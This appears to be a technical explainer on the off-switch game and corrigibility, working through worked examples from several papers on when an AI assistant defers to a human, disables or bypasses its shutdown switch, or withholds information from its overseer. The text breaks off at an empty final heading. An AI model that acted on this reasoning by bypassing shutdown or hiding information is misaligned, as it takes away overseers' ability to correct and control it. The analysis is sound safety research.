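Suppose U is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected reward of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If the human allows the action exactly when it is good, waiting earns 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 10p on average. At p = 0.6, acting earns 2 and waiting earns 6, so the robot should wait.

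### The gain from waiting

A human who never makes a mistake turns U into max(U, 0), because she stops the action whenever U is negative. A robot that decides for itself can only choose between E[U] and 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is the value of perfect information. Its first term is also the utility the robot would expect if it learned U before choosing. Since max(U, 0) is convex in U, Jensen's inequality implies that Δ is never negative.

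A little algebra shows when Δ is positive. Subtracting U from max(U, 0) leaves max(−U, 0), so

Δ = min( E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)] ).

The first expression is the expected harm that the human prevents, which is the gain from waiting rather than acting. The second is the expected benefit that she allows, which is the gain from waiting rather than switching off. Both are positive only if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In that case waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, and otherwise it is no worse than either (Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues).

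In the example, Δ is 10(1 − p) when p is at least one half and 10p when it is less.

| p | Acting | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is almost certain whether its action would help still slightly prefers to wait for the human's decision. Once it is certain, it is indifferent between keeping the off switch working and disabling it.

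Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if the human's choice depends on U. If she allowed the action with the same probability q whatever its value, waiting would earn q · E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning, which would cut the robot's power whether its action was good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed.

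The theorem has these premises:

- The robot is trying to maximise the same reward as the human.
- The human knows U and always makes the right choice.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- There is only one round.
- The robot's prior over U is correct.
- The robot maximises expected reward.

### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then earns 10 with probability p(1 − ε) and −10 with probability (1 − p)ε, which comes to 10(p − ε). For p of at least one half, this is more than 20p − 10 exactly when

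ε < 1 − p.

If the robot acts on its own, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it defers only when the human is wrong less often than that. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time. At p = 0.6 the robot waits for the human, because waiting has an expected value of 5 and acting has an expected value of 2. At p = 0.95 it acts without waiting, because the expected value is 8.5 for waiting and 9 for acting.

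The off-switch game therefore gives the robot an incentive to defer under certain conditions, but does not make it obedient. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result for a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The best robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational; otherwise, a robot that always obeys gives up some reward. They consider some disobedience desirable. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

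A robot that is certain of U is willing to wait only if the human never errs, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in a corollary. If it is certain that U is 10 and she wrongly stops it 10% of the time, waiting loses 1 on average. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves, in a model where the human sends a message about her preferences, that if she is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain for it to leave the switch alone. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, as the robot with p = 0.95 shows.

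Real people probably make more mistakes when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this with the Boltzmann model, in which the human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

In this formula a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she is wrong 12% of the time when U is 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is 1 or −1.

They then assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a distribution, E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to act, which earns μ. Subtracting μ gives

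Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − μ · (1 − E[π(U)]).

The last bracket is the probability that the human presses the switch. The case of negative μ works the same way, except that the alternative is switching off. Both cases fit into one formula, which is their Theorem 2:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to allow better actions.

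For a human who never errs, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and E[π′(U)] is the probability density of U at 0. With μ = 2 and σ = 10, Δ is 3.91 − 0.84 = 3.07. Halving σ to 5 lowers Δ to 1.84 − 0.69 = 1.15, so a robot that is less uncertain about U has less reason to wait.

(Anyone checking the paper should know that it swaps the positive and negative cases in two places, the formula for a certain robot and the proof of Theorem 2. Hadfield-Menell's thesis corrects the first.)

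### Other beliefs and other kinds of mistakes

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumptions that beliefs about U are normally distributed and that people's mistakes follow the formula for π. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who maximises U with some probability and −U otherwise. Because she has only two choices, this description covers every possible mistake. Both players are then rational, as standard game theory requires.

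The robot's best choice depends on just five numbers:

- q, the probability that U is not negative;
- g, the average gain when it is not;
- l, the average loss when U is negative;
- ε₁, the probability that the human stops a good action;
- ε₂, the probability that she allows a bad one.

Acting earns qg − (1 − q)l, and waiting earns q(1 − ε₁)g − (1 − q)ε₂l. Waiting is therefore better than acting when

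(1 − q)(1 − ε₂) · l > q · ε₁ · g.

The left side is the expected harm she prevents and the right side is the expected benefit she blocks. For the robot to wait, waiting must also earn more than 0. (The theorem and corollary in the paper misprint some of the error probabilities. The formulas here use the value of waiting from the paper's proof.)

The two kinds of mistake affect the robot's decision very differently. In the running example at p = 0.95, a careless human who never stops a good action but lets through 90% of the bad ones makes waiting worth 9.05, so the robot defers to her. A cautious human who stops every bad action but also 10% of the good ones makes waiting worth 8.55, so the robot acts without her. This is correct if the only aim is to maximise expected reward, but a safety team would probably rather have the robot defer to the cautious human.

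### How uncertain should the robot be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making the robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and the designer sets how much the robot trusts it. The robot gets the most reward when its uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers its reward, since a robot with no idea what the customer wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

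In the running example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time. If the true p is 0.95 and the designer sets the robot's p to 0.6, the robot waits and earns 8.5 instead of 9. If the true p is 0.6 and the designer sets the robot's p to 0.95, the robot acts and earns 2 instead of 5. Overconfidence therefore loses 3 in this example, six times the 0.5 lost to underconfidence.

### Costs and other sources of information

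Asking takes up a person's time. If waiting reduces the reward by c, the robot in the example waits only when c is less than 10(1 − p − ε), again assuming p is at least 0.5. With a perfect human (ε = 0), this limit is 4 at p = 0.6 and 0.5 at p = 0.95. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the off-switch game hold only when asking for feedback does not reduce the reward.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking from the cost of overseeing, which the human incurs only if she steps in. Suppose the cost of asking is 1 and the cost of overseeing is 2. At p = 0.6, a human who knows U steps in 40% of the time and saves 10 each time. The gain from asking is then 0.4 × (10 − 2) − 1 = 2.2, compared with 4 when both costs are zero.

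A designer could also reward the robot for asking. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and the off-switch game is the special case in which the overseer can only approve the action or shut the AI down. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns about, so the AI doesn't have to be uncertain about what the human wants, but the incentive is only as reliable as those rewards.

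The robot in the original game has no way to learn about U except through the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. If the other source were free and perfect, this would earn 6 at p = 0.6, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time would earn 5. (Over many rounds, the robot may learn enough from the human herself to lose its reason to defer. And if she lacks information that the robot has, even a perfectly rational human may not be worth waiting for.)

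### Errors in the reward function

A robot can be uncertain about the reward and still not consider the possibility that matters. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and can order the robot to take either option, or to shut down before the risky option does any damage.

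With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. This robot is as uncertain about θ as before, but it values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1 and better than shutting down, so nothing the human says about θ can change its decision. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the total is negative whatever the human does.

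Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command solves the problem at first. The human orders the safe option, and if the robot takes the risky one anyway, she shuts it down. This strategy earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route on which the shutdown command doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it.

Carey also tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, and avoids the button when doing so would bring a small benefit, such as spare parts.

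Theorem 1 is still true, but the faulty robot violates its premises, since it doesn't maximise the human's reward and its belief about U is wrong. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for exactly the cases where the designers have made such a mistake. For the theorem to cover all these cases, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation.

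In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot obeyed too little when its model left out features the human cared about, and obeyed more when its model included irrelevant features. They recommend the richer model because it errs on the side of obedience. A richer model might help with a missing feature, but it would not fix Carey's sign error unless the designer had included the opposite sign as a possibility.

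### Deferring is not the same as learning

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds against relying on the theorem. The argument begins with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

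Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob misheard her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 Rob expects from booking without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Rob is only 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, yet an error rate of 2% is enough for him to book without asking. In the running example with p = 0.9, the limit is 10%. The limit is lower here because an unwanted booking loses 5 on average, while wrongly rejecting a wanted one loses 45.

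Rob still satisfies the conditions of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, under which free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off. Neth explains that deferring, unlike learning alone, also takes away an option, because Rob can't book after hearing "no".

In the running example, with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, a robot that hears the human say "stop" should still assign a probability of 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68 to the action being good. If it is free to ignore her, it will act anyway, so listening is worth 9, the same as acting at once. If it has to obey her, waiting is worth 8.5, so it does better by acting at once.

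One reply, close to the view of Milli and colleagues, is that the robot is right to ignore a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, because the robot would defer anyway. If people can send misleading signals, deference depends on the prior, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as the reward function.

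Another reply is that the exceptions might be rare, but Neth answers that a single irreversible action could be catastrophic and that misleading signals are common. High stakes do favour waiting if the robot knows about them. If a bad action in the running example had a payoff of −100 instead of −10, then at p = 0.95 and ε = 0.1 the expected payoff would be 4.5 for acting and 8.05 for waiting, so the robot would defer again. This answers part of the objection, but it too relies on the prior giving the right weight to very bad outcomes.

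### Robots that do not maximise expected reward

Neth also questions whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility. People often give extra weight to the worst outcome or refuse to assign precise probabilities, and they may want their assistants to do the same. Agents that do either sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Some expected-utility maximisers also prefer to avoid it because they suspect that they might not update by Bayes' rule. Neth thinks this suspicion would be reasonable, since exact updating is NP-hard in general and any physical machine can malfunction.

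These objections are weaker against the original game than against the general claim that learning is valuable. When the human never errs and her decision is final, waiting earns max(U, 0). That is at least as much as acting or switching off would earn for every possible U, so the robot can tell that waiting is safe without precise probabilities or Bayes' rule. The objections matter once she can make mistakes, or once the robot chooses for itself after hearing her. Neth draws a similar distinction between the two versions of the game. Even in those cases, caution need not lead a robot to disable the switch, since a robot that cared only about the worst outcome would switch itself off rather than wait for a human who might wrongly allow a bad action.

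Other researchers have changed the robot's preferences instead of defending the premises. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to get a shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown. It argues that uncertainty is not enough, and that the robot should also be unable to rank some pairs of options and should value some things so highly that no amount of anything else can outweigh them.

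Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a strict ranking of this kind. The agent has five separate utility functions, with deference ranked first, followed by keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. With such a ranking, a robot in the running example would wait for the human at p = 0.95 even if she made mistakes 10% of the time, although waiting would then lower its expected reward by 0.5.

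## When the human does not see everything

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth. In the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, each player may have only part of that information.

The game consists of a set of states, a prior over them, a set of possible observations for each player, the joint probability of the two observations in each state, and a payoff function. Chance draws a state s, and each player receives a private observation. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision, as in the original game. Both players earn u_a(s) if the action goes ahead and u_o(s) if it does not.

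In all the examples below, u_o is 0. The state includes the human's preferences, so the original game is the special case in which the human sees the state and the assistant sees nothing. As in that game, there is no penalty for waiting, and both players know the rules and the prior.

### Deleting files

Take the user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which are equally likely, and only the assistant knows what type of code it has. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Running it has these payoffs:

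| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The assistant has three options for each type of code, which makes 3² = 9 rules. For each version, the user can allow or stop the action, which makes 2² = 4 rules, so there are 36 pairs of rules. The expected payoff of a pair is the sum of the payoffs in the cells where the code runs, divided by 4.

If the assistant acts without waiting, it adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the sum for legacy code and −5 + 5 = 0 for modern code. Switching itself off adds 0. What it adds by waiting depends on the user's rule:

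| User allows the action on | Waiting with legacy code | Waiting with modern code | Best expected payoff for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| both versions | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| version 1.0 only | 3 | −5 | 0.75 |
| version 2.0 only | −1 | 5 | 1.75 |
| neither version | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the assistant always waits, its total is the sum of the two middle columns. That sum is at most 4, reached when the user allows the action only on version 2.0, so always waiting earns at most 4/4 = 1. With the same user policy, the assistant can raise the total to 2 + 5 = 7 by running legacy code at once and waiting only with modern code. This pair of policies earns 7/4, more than any of the other 35 pairs.

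### Why the assistant's belief is not enough

An assistant with legacy code assigns probability 1/2 to each version. Acting at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth 1.5 if the user allows the action only on version 1.0, and −0.5 if she allows it only on version 2.0. The assistant's belief about the state is the same in both cases, but its best choice is to wait in the first and to act at once in the second.

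The user's best rule also depends on the assistant's rule. If the assistant waits only with legacy code, the user should allow the action on version 1.0, and if it waits only with modern code, the user should allow it on version 2.0. This circularity does not arise in the original game, because a human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is positive, whatever the robot's rule is.

The coordinator avoids the problem by choosing both rules together. In the CIRL game, the coordinator knows everything the robot knows, so only the human needs a decision rule. Here it sees neither player's observation, so its belief is the prior and it has to give each player a rule. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes its one-round problem in the same way. If each player has ten possible observations, the coordinator has about 60 million pairs of rules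 to choose from (3¹⁰ × 2¹⁰).

### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state to what the human's observation provides. They prove that there is then an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observation is redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. The player who decides needs to know everything relevant that the other player knows, but not the full state.

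To see why, suppose first that the human can work out exactly what the assistant saw. Given any optimal pair of policies, she can then work out what the assistant would have done, and therefore whether the action would have gone ahead. So the assistant can always wait, and the human can allow the action in exactly the cases where it would have gone ahead. The outcomes are the same, so the new pair of policies is also optimal.

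Suppose the assistant sees only a noisy copy of the human's observation. Giving the assistant an exact copy instead cannot lower the best payoff, since the assistant could add the noise itself. With the exact copy, always waiting is optimal by the argument above. An assistant that always waits ignores its observation, so it gets the same payoff with the noisy copy, and always waiting is therefore optimal in the original game too. The proof for a human with a redundant observation is the same, except that the assistant decides, either acting or switching itself off.

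Neither observation is redundant in the file-deletion game, because the version number and the code give no information about each other.

### A better-informed human may get less deference

The assistant does not necessarily wait more as the human learns more. In a second example, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. The assistant sees whether the code is type A or type B, which are also equally likely.

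| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code has a negative expected payoff whether the assistant waits with type A code, type B code or both, so she stops it. If it is 2, she allows it. Given her choices, waiting adds 3 to the sum for each type of code, while acting would add only 2 for type A and 1 for type B, so the assistant should always wait, for an expected payoff of 6/6 = 1.

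If she sees the full version number, the best pair of policies has her allow the action on versions 1.1 and 2.0. This is right for type B but not for type A, which works on version 1.0 and does harm on version 1.1. The assistant should therefore run type A at once, which adds 2 to the total where waiting would add 1, and wait only with type B, which adds 6. The expected payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3, but the assistant now waits only half the time. If it still always waited, the expected payoff would be 7/6, so the extra information would help either way.

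Making the assistant less informed can also make it wait less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and only the assistant sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. The payoffs of fixing few, some and many bugs are 2, 3 and 4 for a novice and −4, −1 and 2 for an expert, and all six combinations are equally likely. The assistant does best by acting at once if there are many bugs and waiting otherwise. But if it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best by acting at once in both cases, because acting adds 8 to the total payoff over the six combinations and waiting adds only 7. It then waits a third of the time instead of two thirds, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 10/6.

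In both examples, the better-informed pair earns more. This fits a result that Garber and colleagues take from Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), which is the two-player counterpart of the result that free information can't hurt a single agent. A coordinated garbling of the two players' observations never raises their best payoff. A garbling adds noise to the observations, and it is coordinated if each player's new observation depends only on that player's old one and on random numbers, which the players may share.

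The restriction matters because processing the two observations together can pass information from one player to the other. Suppose each player sees one of two independent coin flips, and the action earns 2 if the flips differ and −1 if they match. The best pair of policies earns 3/4 on average. If instead the human learns only whether the flips differ and the assistant learns nothing, they earn 1 on average. The players have lost information in one sense, since they can no longer tell which coin landed heads, but the human now knows whether the flips differ, which she could not have worked out from her own coin.

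### Waiting as a signal

When the assistant in the file-deletion game waits, a user who knows its rule can conclude that the code is modern. If it always waited, she would learn nothing from the wait. The assistant can therefore send one bit of information by choosing when to wait, and changing what the players observe can change which bit is most useful.

The signal works only if the human understands it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The robot's sensors show which is the case, but the operator can't see the sensor data and gives a collapse a probability of 0.3. The grab therefore looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, and she would approve it if asked. The robot can only act or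 ask, and asking lowers the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead even when it knows the shelf will collapse.

If the robot asks only when the shelf is about to collapse, and the operator knows this, she stops the grab when asked. The robot is only 50% sure that she has the preferences in this example and would intervene, but the expected gain from this rule is still 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

### Limited communication

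If the assistant could tell the human what it knows, it would not need to signal by waiting. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages before the assistant moves, in which each player picks one message from a fixed list. The messages have no direct effect on the payoff. Longer lists never lower the best payoff, because the players can ignore the extra messages. If the assistant's list is long enough to report its whole observation, the human can learn everything the assistant knows, so in some optimal pair of policies the assistant always waits. In the file-deletion game, two messages are enough, and always waiting then earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the human can report their whole observation, in some optimal pair the assistant never waits.

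Partial communication can reduce deference. Suppose the assistant observes one of three cases and the human observes one of four equally likely signals. Cases 1 and 2 each have a small probability p, and case 3 has probability 1 − 2p. The payoffs in this table are already multiplied by the probability of the assistant's case:

| Human's signal | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
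| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without communication, the assistant should always wait, and the human should allow the action only after signal 4. They earn 30/4 = 7.5. If the assistant has two messages, it should use them to distinguish case 1 from case 2, so that the human can also allow the action when it would earn 5. That leaves no message for case 3, so the assistant acts alone in that case. They earn (15 + 15 + 9.5)/4 = 9.875, compared with 9.75 if the assistant always waited and used one message for two cases. With p = 0.01, the assistant goes from always waiting to waiting 2% of the time. With a third message, it could report every case and always wait again, and they would earn 10.375.

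(Garber and colleagues use 1 where this table has 1.5. With their number, always waiting is equally good when there are two messages, so their example does not quite prove the claim, but this small change repairs it.)

Restricting the human's messages can also reduce deference. In another example, the best assistant waits 40% of the time if the human can send it one bit and 20% of the time if she can't send anything.

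### A human who ignores what waiting reveals

To test whether these odd results occur only because the players use waiting as a code, Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores the assistant's choice and allows the action if its expected payoff is positive given only her own observation.

The results stay the same. In the file-deletion game, running the code has an expected payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so this user allows it only on version 2.0, as in the optimal pair. The assistant's best response is still to run legacy code at once. Her rule is a compromise between the two types of code, and the assistant bypasses her when it knows it doesn't suit the code it has. The examples with three versions and with the novice and expert programmers also give the same policies as before.

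But with this human, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose she sees a number from 1 to 3, the assistant sees a letter, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the number, she allows the action only when it is 1, because the action's average payoff when the number is 2 is −0.5. The assistant's best response is then always to wait, which gives an expected payoff of 2/6 = 1/3. If she sees only whether the number is 3, she allows the action whenever the number isn't 3, because the average payoff over the other four cells is 0.25. The assistant then waits if it sees A and switches itself off if it sees B, which raises the expected payoff to 3/6 = 1/2. A human who knew that the assistant waits only for A could get 1/2 even when she saw the number. An assistant that helps someone who ignores the signal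 therefore has a reason to keep information from her.

### Finding the best pair is hard

If the human ignores the signal, the assistant's best policy is easy to compute, because her rule is fixed and the assistant can choose its best response to each observation separately. Finding the best pair of policies is much harder. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether some pair earns at least a given amount is NP-complete. This is still easier than the general Dec-POMDP problem, which is NEXP-complete, because with only one round the policies are short tables and one can check a proposed pair by adding up its payoffs.

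The hardness proof uses the MAX-CUT problem, which is to decide whether a network of n points, some of them joined by lines, can be divided into two groups with at least k lines running between the groups. In the corresponding game, each player sees one point, drawn independently and uniformly at random. The action earns n² if a line joins the two points, −n⁴ if both players see the same point, and 0 otherwise.

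The assistant should never act alone. Whatever point it sees, the human has the same one with probability 1/n, and the penalty outweighs anything the action could earn with the other points. For the same reason, the points for which the assistant waits must not overlap with those for which the human allows the action. Each line between these two groups earns n² with probability 1/n², which adds 1 to the expected payoff. The best payoff is therefore the largest possible number of lines between two groups, so a fast algorithm for the game would also solve MAX-CUT. For a triangle, the answer is 2, with one point in one group and two in the other.

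### Interfering with what the human sees

The assistant can change what the human observes in the partially observable assistance games of Emmons and colleagues, but not in the off-switch game. An assistant's action counts as observation interference if another available action has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives the human a strictly more informative signal. "More informative" is meant in the sense of Blackwell's theorem, so the signal after interference is a noisy copy of the signal the other action would have given.

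Sometimes the best assistant reveals bad news. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If logging is off, she should not run the experiment, so they earn 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and they earn 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with the human's observations.

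An assistant with private information may have to interfere with the human's observations to act optimally. Suppose the human asks for a list of available versions of a program and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. If the list has three versions and one is compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the two incompatible versions, she always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference, although the human can treat the list as if it were complete.

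This is consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt. The theorem compares a signal with a noisy copy of itself, and the shortened list is a noisy copy of the full list only if the assistant removes versions without using what it knows about compatibility. Here it removes exactly the incompatible versions, so a human who knows its policy learns something from the shortened list that the full list does not contain.

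Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if the assistant could switch to another one that has the same effects on the state and reward but is more informative to a human who knows which policy the assistant is using. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. If a more informative policy is available, the human can add the noise herself and act as before, so the pair loses nothing by switching. The sequence of ever more informative policies could be endless, so they choose the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy.

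A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form correct probabilities about the world. Interference may make her less certain, but it doesn't mislead her, so Emmons and colleagues do not call it deception.

### Other reasons to interfere

The theorem about policies guarantees only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference, and that pair may require strange behaviour from the human. Suppose she has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors of different brands, and getting her preferred brand is worth 1. Later the assistant will choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with a graphics processor, and getting her preferred type is worth 10. If all her possible preferences are equally likely and she picks her favourite brand, they earn 1 + 5 = 6 on average, because the assistant can't infer from her choice whether she wants a graphics processor and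 so picks the right type only half the time.

The assistant can instead make one of the two computers look as if it had a graphics processor. The human's choice then shows which type she prefers, and they earn 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. They could earn the same without interference if she picked the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary", but people are unlikely to invent such a code. Messages from the assistant don't solve the problem, because the human has the information the assistant lacks. If both players can send unlimited free messages, some optimal pair of policies avoids interference and needs no such code.

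Interference can also help a human who makes mistakes. In an example with two command options, the worse option is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which option is better. With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 (a larger β means fewer mistakes), she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

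Length plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues introduce this as a case where a long document is easier to misread. The manual does worse because she sometimes learns from it that the options differ by only 1, and then she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, she does so 2% of the time. The summary's advantage also depends on how often she errs. With β = 0.1, the manual is better, yielding 2.60 compared with 2.39 for the summary.

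The paper also simulates a game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them and can hide products from her. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself. With a more rational human, hiding too many products wasted her knowledge of the first numbers. The assistant gained more from hiding products when it saw more of the second numbers, and it did best to hide nothing when it saw none of them.

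### Is it bad if the best assistant does not defer?

Garber and colleagues give two reasons to worry when an optimal pair has the assistant bypass the switch, even though such a pair earns the highest possible expected payoff. First, it helps to understand when assistants have an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case the pair with the highest payoff may not be the one she would want.

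In the file-deletion game, the optimal pair and the best pair that always waits differ only when the code is legacy and the version is 1.0. In that state, the optimal assistant runs the code and earns 3, while the user stops the assistant that waits. Always waiting is therefore better only if the payoff function overstates the benefit of running the code in that state by more than 3. Waiting also does not prevent the optimal pair's one mistake, running legacy code on version 2.0, because the user allows it there too.

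An assistant that waits and also reports the type of code earns 2, more than either pair. This suggests that designers should improve what the assistant can tell people before accepting less deference or a lower payoff. But the report has to be complete, as the example with two messages shows. Emmons and colleagues expect assistants to have reasons to interfere even when they can send text, because messages take up people's time and people may not understand them. They suggest that assistants could disclose their interference and let users override it.

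Nayebi proves results about agents that rank deference above their task, using an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game. These agents also receive a penalty for any first move that permanently removes later options. In the file-deletion game without messages, an assistant that put waiting first would give up 3/4 of a point on average.

Garber and colleagues assume that waiting does not reduce the payoff, that both players want the same thing, that the human is rational and that the game lasts one round. They expect some of these assumptions to fail in practice. Their results describe optimal policies and best responses, so an algorithm that finds neither may behave differently. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

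## Shutdown over many steps and with many agents

The off-switch game ends after one decision. An assistant that works for someone for months keeps learning about her, and it loses every later chance to act if it is switched off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Much of the debate over longer games is about whether an assistant's uncertainty about the reward can keep it corrigible.

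### Why deference fades

In the off-switch example, the action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Waiting for a human who never errs has expected value 10p, which is a straight line in p. Deciding without the human has expected value max(20p − 10, 0), which is convex in p. The gain from waiting is the difference between the two, and it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

Suppose the assistant starts at p = 0.5 and also overhears remarks that are right 80% of the time.

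| Supporting remarks so far | p | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

A contrary remark can restore the gain. If one follows two supporting remarks, p returns to 0.8 and the gain to 2. But the gain is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality new evidence can't raise it on average, and it shrinks to zero as the assistant approaches certainty. Any fixed penalty for asking therefore eventually exceeds the gain. At p = 0.95 the gain is 0.5, so the assistant stops deferring if the penalty is 1.

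If the same decision comes up repeatedly, the assistant has more reason to ask at the start, because it can reuse the answer. With three rounds left and p = 0.95, acting every time is worth 27. Asking once and then following the answer is worth 0.95 × 30 − 1 = 27.5. So the assistant asks once, and would have a reason to ask again only if the person's wishes could change. With a 5% chance of a reversal each round, p falls from 1 to 0.86 after three rounds, and the gain from asking is back above 1.

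### Staying on to try something else

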